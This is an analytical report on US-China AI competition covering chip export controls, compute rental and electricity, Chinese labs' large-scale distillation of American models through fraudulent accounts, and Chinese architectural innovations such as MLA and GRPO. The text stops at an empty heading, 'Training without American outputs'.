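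Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, and until last month they could often do so legally. Company filings show that ByteDance gained access to more than 2,000 Nvidia B200s in Norway through a Singaporean subsidiary (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). ByteDance accounted for 73% of the 2025 revenue of Nscale, the British company that supplied the chips. Renting is harder to measure than smuggling because no chip enters China, so estimates of compute inside the country miss it completely.

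### Electricity

China has a large advantage in electricity. *US vs China*, an anonymous compilation, reports that China generated about 10,400 terawatt-hours in 2024, 2.4 times the American total, and added about 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, compared with 60 in the United States. The capacity comparison somewhat overstates China's advantage if more of its new capacity is solar, which produces nothing at night, but IFP also says China has several times the American capacity.

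For now, China has too few advanced chips to make full use of this advantage. Horinger has 170 megawatts of power for its computers, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, all the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would need less than two gigawatts. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts existing data centre capacity of all kinds at more than 24 gigawatts in China and 56 gigawatts in the United States, though published estimates for China differ 15-fold.

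Plentiful power makes inferior chips more usable. Huawei sells a system that links 384 Ascend chips to make up for the weakness of each one, but IFP estimates that Nvidia's best servers do 2.5 times as much work per watt. That is a serious drawback where power is scarce, but tolerable in Inner Mongolia, where it is plentiful. Electricity would matter much more if China obtained millions of additional chips, or if American companies couldn't connect new data centres fast enough to use the chips they have.

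### How the controls have changed

The United States first targeted chip manufacturing, working with the Dutch government from 2019 to keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. In October 2022 it restricted exports of the chips themselves and of a wider range of chipmaking tools. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its flagship chip that complied with the new limits, and DeepSeek used it for V3 and R1. The US government tightened the rules in 2023, blocking sales of the H800 to China, and again in 2024. Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, the H20, had far less processing power, but its fast memory made it useful for inference.

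In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration stopped enforcing it in May 2025 without replacing it. According to Feith, this appears to have allowed Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore to buy Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell generation, which companies in China still couldn't buy. The Commerce Department said on 31 May 2026 that sales to such subsidiaries needed a licence.

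Policy on older chips changed direction several times. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. Chinese regulators then told companies not to buy it. In November President Trump refused to let China have the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip with half the performance of a B300. But in December his administration approved the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20.

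By April 2026 China had not received any H200s. US licensing conditions were fairly strict, but Feith thinks resistance in Beijing may also have been responsible. Some officials may have wanted to make Chinese laboratories rely on Huawei, and others may have been holding out for Blackwells.

The latest change covers rented compute. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS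 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, so roughly 220 of them reach the threshold.

Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to split a large contract among several sites. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Officials also fear that traders in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand will pass advanced chips on, so the rule requires licences for most shipments of these chips to those countries unless the buyer is an American company.

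China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures two days before the rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). It is too early to measure the rule's effect on Chinese models, but The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited people familiar with Moonshot's plans who said the company expected to take a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it lost all its overseas compute.

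### Whether the controls work

Moonshot's forecast is some of the most direct evidence that compute limits a leading Chinese laboratory. It comes from anonymous sources and describes a complete cut-off that may not happen, but it fits public statements by leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, who have all called the shortage of advanced chips a major constraint. Smuggling also suggests a shortage, because buyers wouldn't take the legal risk if Huawei could meet their needs.

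Removing the controls could change the balance quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimated that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress (IFP) calculated that unlimited H200 sales would reduce the American advantage in new compute to between 1.2 and 6.7 to one. Chinese laboratories would pay about 50% more than American ones for the same training capacity, but the Chinese government could cover part of the difference.

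Opponents argue that the controls push China to make its own chips and to use the ones it has more efficiently. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*, written when Washington blocked the H20, accepted that such restrictions might buy time but said they were not a strategy. In 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American controls, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Epoch AI's production figures make that claim hard to believe.

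There is better evidence that Chinese developers changed how they worked. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counted how often developers copied public language-model repositories to build on their code. Around major US policy announcements, weekly copies per repository rose by 0.143 for repositories associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. After October 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save compute. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that China's open ecosystem lets it innovate close to the frontier despite limited compute.

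These findings don't show that the controls caused the shift. The Chinese government was already promoting open-source software, and interest in language models was growing quickly in the same years. The increase in copying is also modest, at about one extra copy of each repository every seven weeks. Still, efficiency benefits China, and it will remain useful if chips become plentiful.

The argument that export controls push China toward self-reliance assumes that China would put less effort into its own chips if it could buy American ones, but Chinese regulators restricted the H20 when Washington was ready to sell it. Feith adds that China built up its solar, battery and high-speed rail industries without comparable US controls to provoke it. IFP expects Chinese demand to exceed Huawei's output for years, so imported chips would mostly add to Huawei's production rather than replace it. The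 controls may still have made Chinese companies more willing to use Huawei's software despite its flaws, and that use helps Huawei improve it.

Chinese chipmaking is improving, but so are Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in the supply of usable memory to shrink from 73:1 in 2026 to 11:1 in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per unit of memory grows from nearly 3:1 to 9:1. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia an overall advantage of about 200:1 in 2026 and 100:1 in 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese memory. Smuggled memory would help, but even with ten times the domestic supply, Huawei's output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's in 2028.

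These projections depend on China continuing to have trouble getting chipmaking tools. It still buys many from Japanese and Dutch suppliers, and from American firms that export from other countries. Feith considers this possibly the most important gap in the controls, because a chipmaking tool adds to China's compute every year, unlike a chip, which adds to it only once.

### What better algorithms mean for controls

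On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of turning compute into ability, had dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. This account of recent progress complicates the case for denying China chips.

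China has enough compute for a training run of that size. Epoch AI puts Horinger's peak speed at 1.6 × 10^20 eight-bit operations per second. If a training run achieved 30% of that, the time needed for 10^26 operations would be

10^26 / (0.3 × 1.6 × 10^20) ≈ 2.1 million seconds,

or about 24 days. This is an idealised calculation, because Huawei's software might not sustain 30% and the site's owner may not want to give all of it to one job. Even at a third of that efficiency, though, the run would take less than three months. Chip controls therefore can't be counted on to stop a Chinese laboratory from training a frontier model once it knows how.

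Discovering a method takes more compute than using one that is already known. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with his other statement. Laboratories find better algorithms by running large numbers of experiments, most of which never lead to a released model, so the compute used for the final run excludes much of what was used to discover the method. A laboratory with 36 times as much compute can test many more ideas, and at larger scales. It can also serve more customers and run more AI agents, both of which the controls limit directly.

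How long export controls delay China depends on how quickly discoveries spread. If Chinese laboratories learn a new method within months, from published research or from the outputs of American models, they get the benefit without having to run the failed experiments. If American companies keep their methods secret, their advantage in experiments can accumulate. Better algorithms also make every existing chip more productive, including those already in China, so a fixed number of chips will eventually be enough to train a model that was out of reach when the controls began. Export controls can delay China in reaching a given level of ability, but to preserve the American lead they have to keep doing so at each new level.

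## How Chinese laboratories keep up with less computing power

Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier with far less compute than their American competitors. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways they might do it: inventing more efficient methods, copying others' methods, and training on the answers of stronger models. All three work to some extent, but a method narrows the gap only if it helps Chinese laboratories more than American ones. If one company has ten times as much compute as another and both learn to train the same model with half the compute, the first company still has a tenfold advantage.

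Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

### Inventing better methods

Scarce computing power gives Chinese engineers a strong reason to economise. Chan told Congress that Chinese models rely heavily on "mixture of experts" designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each piece of text. Engineers also store parameters as less precise numbers, a technique called quantisation. Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to run on four-bit numbers, which take up a quarter of the memory of sixteen-bit ones. This helps because China is short of fast memory, although some research has found that very low precision makes models worse. DeepSeek and Moonshot have also redesigned attention, the part of a model that relates each word to the words before it, so that handling long documents takes fewer computing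 resources.

Epoch AI adds that a poorer laboratory may be more willing to try an untested design, because a failed training run costs it less. But testing ideas also takes compute, and some of the best ones, such as the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, bring larger gains at larger scales. Richer companies can also pay researchers more. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living.

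Google developed the Transformer, and OpenAI developed the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI sees this as a sign that laboratories with more compute innovate faster, though it concedes that some of these inventions may not have needed much. Chinese laboratories also often release their weights and describe their methods, so an American company can apply a good Chinese idea to a much larger stock of chips. Chinese inventions have improved Chinese models, but they probably haven't narrowed the gap with American models much.

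### Copying what others have found

Laboratories that copy others avoid many failed experiments, and even knowing that something can be done helps them. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other laboratories built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its version, R1, with 4 × 10^24 operations, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

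A small team can get far with little information. When Google DeepMind had revealed only the outline of AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a group of academics built a similar one within seven months. Their system scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for the original, and used about half as much compute.

Some methods also leak or are stolen. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, said that a valuable secret about training may be a single sentence, and that researchers carry such secrets in their heads when they change jobs. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company builds its technology. In January 2026 an American court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking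 confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. Neither theft shows that a Chinese laboratory built a better model as a result.

Copying probably favours the follower somewhat, because the leader has more secrets worth copying. But even a laboratory that understood a new American model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the Americans would keep advancing during that time. Copying has not removed the need for research either, since MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

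### How distillation works

Google researchers introduced the best-known version of distillation in 2015. For a question *x*, they adjusted the model in training, called the student, to reduce

L = −Σ p_T(y | x) log p_S(y | x),

where p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher (the model it learns from) and the student give to each possible answer *y*, and the sum covers all the answers. The student therefore learns which wrong answers the teacher found nearly right, as well as which one it preferred.

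A customer of a closed model sees only the text it produces, not the full set of probabilities, so for each piece of the teacher's text the sum above shrinks to a single term, −log p_S of the piece that the teacher wrote. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open American model Olmo 3, explains that people now use "distillation" to mean training on synthetic data, which is material that a model has written.

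Developers start with a set of questions. Lambert says good questions are often the hardest part to get, especially if there must be a way to check the answers automatically. The developers then send the questions to the teacher model and save its answers. They prefer answers that include a reasoning trace, the working a model writes out as it solves a problem. American companies usually hide or summarise these traces, partly because they are so useful to competitors.

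Next the developers discard answers that are wrong or badly written and train the student to reproduce the rest piece by piece. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, has used data sets of around a million questions. It can also leave traces, such as Chinese models that introduce themselves as Claude.

Reuters describes a small example from 2024, in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 Chinese and English examples to train a 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to teams because they can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it indefinitely.

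The last stage is reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behavior that led to success. Developers can't replace it with another model's answers, because the model has to learn from its own attempts. It has also become a larger part of training. For example, Z.ai trained GLM-5 with one stage of fine-tuning and then three of reinforcement learning, according to Interconnects.

Distillation helps reinforcement learning get started. If a student has a probability *p* of solving a problem, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is

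1 − (1 − p)^16.

At *p* = 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is under 2%, so the student almost never has a success to learn from. If imitating a teacher raises *p* to 5%, the chance rises to 56%. Once successes are common, reinforcement learning can raise *p* further.

But a laboratory can train a reasoning model without a teacher model. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning. The process was less efficient and the results were a little odd, but it worked. Beren says the harder problems are building varied tasks that a model cannot cheat on and checking its answers reliably, and a teacher model's answers don't solve those.

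### What a student can learn

The clearest public measurements of distillation come from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. All of these models are Chinese, so the results show what distillation can do but not how much Chinese laboratories have gained from American models. Epoch AI reports the scores on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

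| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are those a model uses for each piece of text. On AIME, the largest student scored about nine-tenths as high as R1, but the smallest scored little more than a third as high. Even the smallest student did fairly well on MATH, whose problems are easier. On GPQA, which requires knowledge of science as well as reasoning, the smallest student scored only about nine points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

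The training took little compute because DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples, averaging some 5,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), or about 4 billion tokens in total. Epoch AI calculates that distillation let the distilled models match a given score on the MATH benchmark with a hundredth or less of the pretraining compute otherwise needed, but that on the GPQA benchmark it reduced the compute only several-fold. The saving on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how much compute it takes to match a model on every task.

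Distilled models tend to be weakest at recalling facts. OpenAI's "mini" models, which are distilled from its larger ones, often do worse than those models on tests of knowledge, but people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Arena's voters preferred the best American model to the best Chinese one at the same rate in March 2026. A distilled model can seem very close to the model it was distilled from in ordinary conversation and still be well behind on harder or more obscure questions.

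The strongest model isn't always the best teacher for distillation. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that developers of open models have struggled to use the most capable models as teachers, and that a smaller one often works better. Some student models even get worse. He thinks distillation helps most when a laboratory enters a field where it is far behind, such as advanced physics problems, and needs a first set of good examples.

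Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that a student model picks up general reasoning ability, which can improve its performance in biology or cyber security even if the teacher's answers contained little about either. The teacher's safeguards against misuse do not carry over. If Anthropic is right, counting the questions a laboratory asked in each field would underestimate what its model gained.

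### The evidence of large-scale use

During 2026, American companies and officials repeatedly accused Chinese laboratories of extracting abilities from American models. In February OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek and others were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to do this (Mahmood, 2026). The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the exchanges involved programming, the use of software tools and other work that agents do. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to it within a day.

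Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the laboratories reached it through intermediaries and accounts under false identities. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that also serves Chinese students, programmers and hobbyists who want to use American models. Some of its traders sell records of their customers' conversations to AI developers, so a laboratory can obtain a teacher model's answers without querying the model itself.

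Anthropic's September figures, which cover seven Chinese laboratories, were much larger. The table shows the totals the company published for five of them, with daily averages calculated from those totals.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
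| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek had gone from 150,000 exchanges with Claude in total to more than that every day. Not all the exchanges in these counts were solely for collecting training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and gave the customers its replies, saving at least some of them for training. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems. This is a different kind of dependence, because the laboratory uses a stronger model to do development work as well as to supply answers.

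In April, a White House memo also accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called distillation a "fragile" foundation for building models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

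They also called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. The volume alone doesn't establish that, because "billions" of tokens could describe a modest project or an enormous one. DeepSeek needed about 4 billion to distil R1 into small models.

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic also supports export controls. It argued in February that people were wrong to take Chinese progress as proof that the controls had failed, because much of that progress depended on American models. Outsiders can't check the account data Anthropic used to identify the laboratories, although it says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own systems.

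Many of the more than 300 Chinese documents in the Reuters review published in November 2026 describe using American models quite openly. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate and refine training material in languages other than Chinese. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating teams of AI agents, then trained a smaller model to do the same. In an earlier review, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), Reuters found similar work by military researchers.

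Reuters also found that Chinese companies had developed software to automate distillation, and that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheap enough for factories. But the government documents contain no instruction to distil American models. The review confirms that the practice is common in China but does not show how much it contributed to any leading model.

### The Chinese reply and the legal position

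In September a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, called the accusations "unfounded" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said that distillation was a neutral technique used around the world, including by American companies, and accused Washington of a double standard. It promised countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment.

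The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique. Google distils its large Gemini models into cheaper ones, and Toner describes academic use as widely accepted. American companies also learn from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early stages of fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. But Moonshot had released K2.5 openly, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' output to train competing ones. The American complaint is mainly that Chinese laboratories broke those terms and used false accounts, which the ministry's defence of distillation does not address.

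Distillation is not in itself illegal. Breaking terms of service is a breach of contract, which is hard to pursue against a foreign firm that used someone else's name. Toner suggests that recreating a competitor's training data in this way could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means, though this is not settled law. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned Chinese regulators that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side said it was open to acting in such cases but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

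### How much distillation explains

Distillation favours the laboratory with less computing power more clearly than inventing or copying does, because the leader has no stronger competitor to learn from. It also gives the follower some of the benefit of the leader's compute. Lambert points out that buying answers from an American model is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips, and that a company that can't get enough chips may have spare money to spend on those answers.

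Opinions vary widely on how important distillation is. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations described it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the main factor. Beren thinks its effect is oversold, though he works at Zyphra, an American company that also distils models and so has some interest in defending the practice.

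Using the February figures and assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert originally estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The equivalent data set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, so the larger amount was enough to improve a model meaningfully, but he did not think it was crucial. He considered DeepSeek's share negligible.

The September figures weaken that part of Lambert's argument. On the same assumptions, Alibaba's exchanges alone would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek's use was no longer small. But volume is a crude measure, because developers discard many answers and use others only to grade or tidy data they already have. After Kimi K3 launched, Lambert still thought distillation was becoming less important as reinforcement learning grew. He also noted that Claude Fable 5 came out too late for its outputs to have contributed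 much to training K3 or GLM-5.2, although outputs from older Claude models could have.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed to approach the frontier several-fold, but not tenfold. The evidence for this is thin. Olmo 3 outperformed similar open models with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of the reason, and OpenAI's mini models may be several times smaller than the models they learned from. If the saving were fourfold, ByteDance's Seed, with about a fifth of OpenAI's compute, would be nearly level with OpenAI. DeepSeek, with less than a thirty-sixth, would still be short by a factor of nine or more. Distillation could therefore explain much of the catch-up at some companies while leaving much unexplained at others.

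US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in September, saying that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". That is probably true of a laboratory that only distils. But a model distilled from another can surpass it through reinforcement learning. Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which was for a time better than the larger Opus models that had helped to train it.

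Losing access to American models would probably slow Chinese laboratories down without stopping them. Beren observes that American companies pay human experts billions of dollars to write out solutions, and that China has plenty of experts who could do the same, though this would be slower and more expensive. According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, the setback would be temporary and would hurt independent laboratories most. Large technology companies would suffer less because they have their own data, such as ByteDance's videos and the records Xiaomi collects from its devices.

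## How to tell original innovation from imitation

Chinese laboratories have invented methods of their own and have also trained on the outputs of American models. The balance of power depends on how fast they would improve without those outputs. Nobody can observe this directly, but several kinds of evidence are relevant.

### Two hypotheses and the range between them

One hypothesis is that Chinese progress depends on a continuing flow from American models. The other is that it would go on at much the same pace without them. Both could be partly true, so it helps to put a number on the difference. Let *s* be the share of China's rate of progress that would disappear if the flow stopped. If Chinese models were until then keeping pace at a lag of L₀ months, the lag after *t* months would be

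L(t) = L₀ + s·t.

If *s* is 0, the lag stays the same. If *s* is 0.25, the lag grows by three months over a year. If *s* is 1, Chinese models stop improving and fall a month further behind every month. The share could differ between companies and could fall over time as laboratories found substitutes.

Originality is different from independence. An engineer who builds a standard model from published papers is imitating, but the US government cannot cut off access to those papers. A laboratory with original ideas may still need a stronger model's outputs to begin training its own. Evidence that Chinese researchers are inventive therefore supports the second hypothesis only indirectly.

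| Test | Expected if progress depends on American models | Expected if it would continue without them |
|---|---|---|
| Who published a method first | Chinese papers mostly refine American methods | Chinese laboratories publish some important methods first |
| American adoption | American laboratories find little worth using | American laboratories use Chinese methods |
| Training without American outputs | Most of the gains disappear | Most of the gains remain |
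| Held-out tests | Scores fall sharply on unfamiliar tasks | Scores hold up |
| New capabilities | American models always get there first | Chinese models sometimes get there first |
| Resemblance | Chinese models write and make mistakes like particular American ones | They are no more alike than unrelated models |
| Loss of access | The lag grows | The lag stays about the same |

### Who published first

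The ideas behind all these models came mainly from the United States. Besides the Transformer and the first reasoning models, Epoch AI lists scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model's errors fall as its size, training data and compute increase. OpenAI published the best-known version in 2020 and used it to justify much larger training runs. Even scaling laws are hard to credit to one country, because researchers at a Californian laboratory owned by the Chinese company Baidu had described similar patterns in 2017.

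DeepSeek's best-known contributions came later and are narrower, but they are real inventions. One of them, multi-head latent attention (MLA), reduces the memory a model needs while running. For each token it reads, a model computes a "key", which helps determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and a "value", which holds the information to pass on. The model stores both in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them, so the cache grows with every token.

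A model has many attention heads, each of which looks for a different kind of connection and has its own keys and values. With n heads and d numbers in each key or value, every layer of the model must store 2nd numbers per token. DeepSeek's engineers reasoned that these numbers overlap a good deal. For a token represented by the vector *h*, MLA computes and stores one short vector, *c*, and rebuilds the keys and values from it when needed:

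c = W_down h, k = W_K c, v = W_V c.

The three W's are tables of numbers that the model learns in training. Suppose a model has 128 heads, 128 numbers per key and 512 numbers in *c*. Ordinary attention stores 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, and MLA stores 512, which is 64 times fewer. The design in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also stores a small vector that records the token's position, so the real saving is slightly less.

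Google researchers had already shrunk the cache by making attention heads share keys and values. DeepSeek introduced MLA with its V2 model in 2024. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the Google methods performed worse than ordinary attention, while MLA saved memory and performed better. MLA was a new answer to a problem American researchers had been working on for years, and it suited a country short of fast memory.

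The other contribution, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. A model in training needs to know whether an answer was better or worse than it should have expected. The standard method, which OpenAI published in 2017, trains a second model, the value model, to predict the expected score. That second model is often about as large as the first. DeepSeek's researchers dropped it in 2024. They have the model answer the same question several times and compare each answer's score, *r*, with the rest of the group:

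A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

Training then makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two of eight answers are right and score 1 while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Comparing answers within the group replaces the value model, but it requires generating more answers.

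GRPO had forerunners too. In 2019, researchers in Amsterdam used the average of several attempts as a baseline. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question if all its answers are wrong, so a laboratory that uses it may have more reason to distil, at least at the start.

### New methods in the 2026 models

The technical reports on the leading Chinese models of 2026 describe a mixture of new, improved and borrowed methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's own account of the model, introduces a form of attention that merges the cached entries of neighbouring tokens and then uses only the most relevant merged entries. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27% as much computation for each new token as the company's previous model, V3.2, and 10% as much cache.

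V4 also changes how information passes from layer to layer. In most models, each layer adds its output to a single running total. Researchers at ByteDance had proposed keeping several totals in parallel and mixing them at every layer, but DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. Mixing can enlarge the signal at each layer, and these increases compound. An increase of 10% at each of 60 layers, for example, would multiply the signal about 300-fold. DeepSeek prevented this by requiring that each mixing table contain no negative numbers and that every row and column add up to one, which guarantees that mixing cannot enlarge the signal. This solved a problem in a Chinese idea, and DeepSeek could not have copied the solution from an American model unless an American laboratory had privately done the same thing.

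*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, published in September 2026, describes DeepSeek's second versions of both methods. But V4 is still a Transformer, and it uses Muon, a training procedure that Keller Jordan and colleagues in the United States published in 2024.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has a similar mixture. Its main novelty is Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces the growing cache in most layers with a fixed-size table. SemiAnalysis traces the idea through several steps. Early versions added each new token's information to the table, which blurred old and new information together. A later design, DeltaNet, checked what the table already held for a given key and corrected only the error. Gated DeltaNet, from researchers at MIT and Nvidia, let the whole table fade at an adjustable rate. Moonshot gave each part of the table its own rate, so the model can keep some kinds of information while forgetting others.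 *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that Moonshot's forgetting rule becomes Gated DeltaNet's when all the rates are equal. Kimi Delta Attention is therefore a useful refinement of Gated DeltaNet.

Moonshot's Attention Residuals depart further from earlier designs. They let each layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers instead of receiving only their sum, and SemiAnalysis reports that they make training about 1.25 times as efficient. Moonshot puts the total efficiency gain over Kimi K2 at about 2.5 times. If the gains multiply, the other changes account for about a factor of two, including better training data, whose origin Moonshot does not give, and an American method called LatentMoE.

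The history of LatentMoE shows how little a list of first publications can tell us about who is innovating and who is imitating. Google researchers introduced the modern mixture-of-experts layer in 2017. In 2024 DeepSeek divided it into many small experts, plus a few shared ones that process every token. Nvidia used that arrangement in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and credited the DeepSeek team. In *LatentMoE* (2026), published in January, Nvidia researchers compressed each token before sending it to the experts, which reduces traffic between chips. Six months later Moonshot used a modified version in K3. Halving the amount of data sent to each expert let Moonshot use 16 experts per token instead of 8 without increasing traffic.

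### Whether American laboratories use Chinese methods

Nvidia's use of DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design is good evidence that the design has value, because Nvidia has plenty of chips and does not need to copy a poorer laboratory's methods just to save computing power. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also cites DeepSeek, alongside earlier work by researchers at Meta, for training a model to predict several tokens at once. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3, an open American model, with a modified form of DeepSeek's GRPO.

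Chinese laboratories also borrow from American ones at every stage. DeepSeek trained V4 to combine the skills of several specialist models, using a technique it credits partly to the American laboratory Thinking Machines. Thinking Machines has itself used output from Kimi, a Chinese model, to help train its own model.

All this evidence comes from companies that publish their methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal little about how they train their best models. They may have adopted MLA or GRPO, or they may have found something better years earlier and kept it secret, in which case DeepSeek was only the first to publish. A widely used method can also lose popularity. K3 still uses MLA in a quarter of its attention layers, but SemiAnalysis says the other leading open-weight models, including V4, have moved away from it towards methods based on Google's sharing of keys and values. It attributes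 the change to the extra work MLA requires when an agent has to read long inputs.

American adoption of their methods shows that Chinese laboratories have produced useful ideas. It is weaker evidence about *s*, since a company can develop a better form of attention and still rely on Claude to write its training examples.

### Training without American outputs

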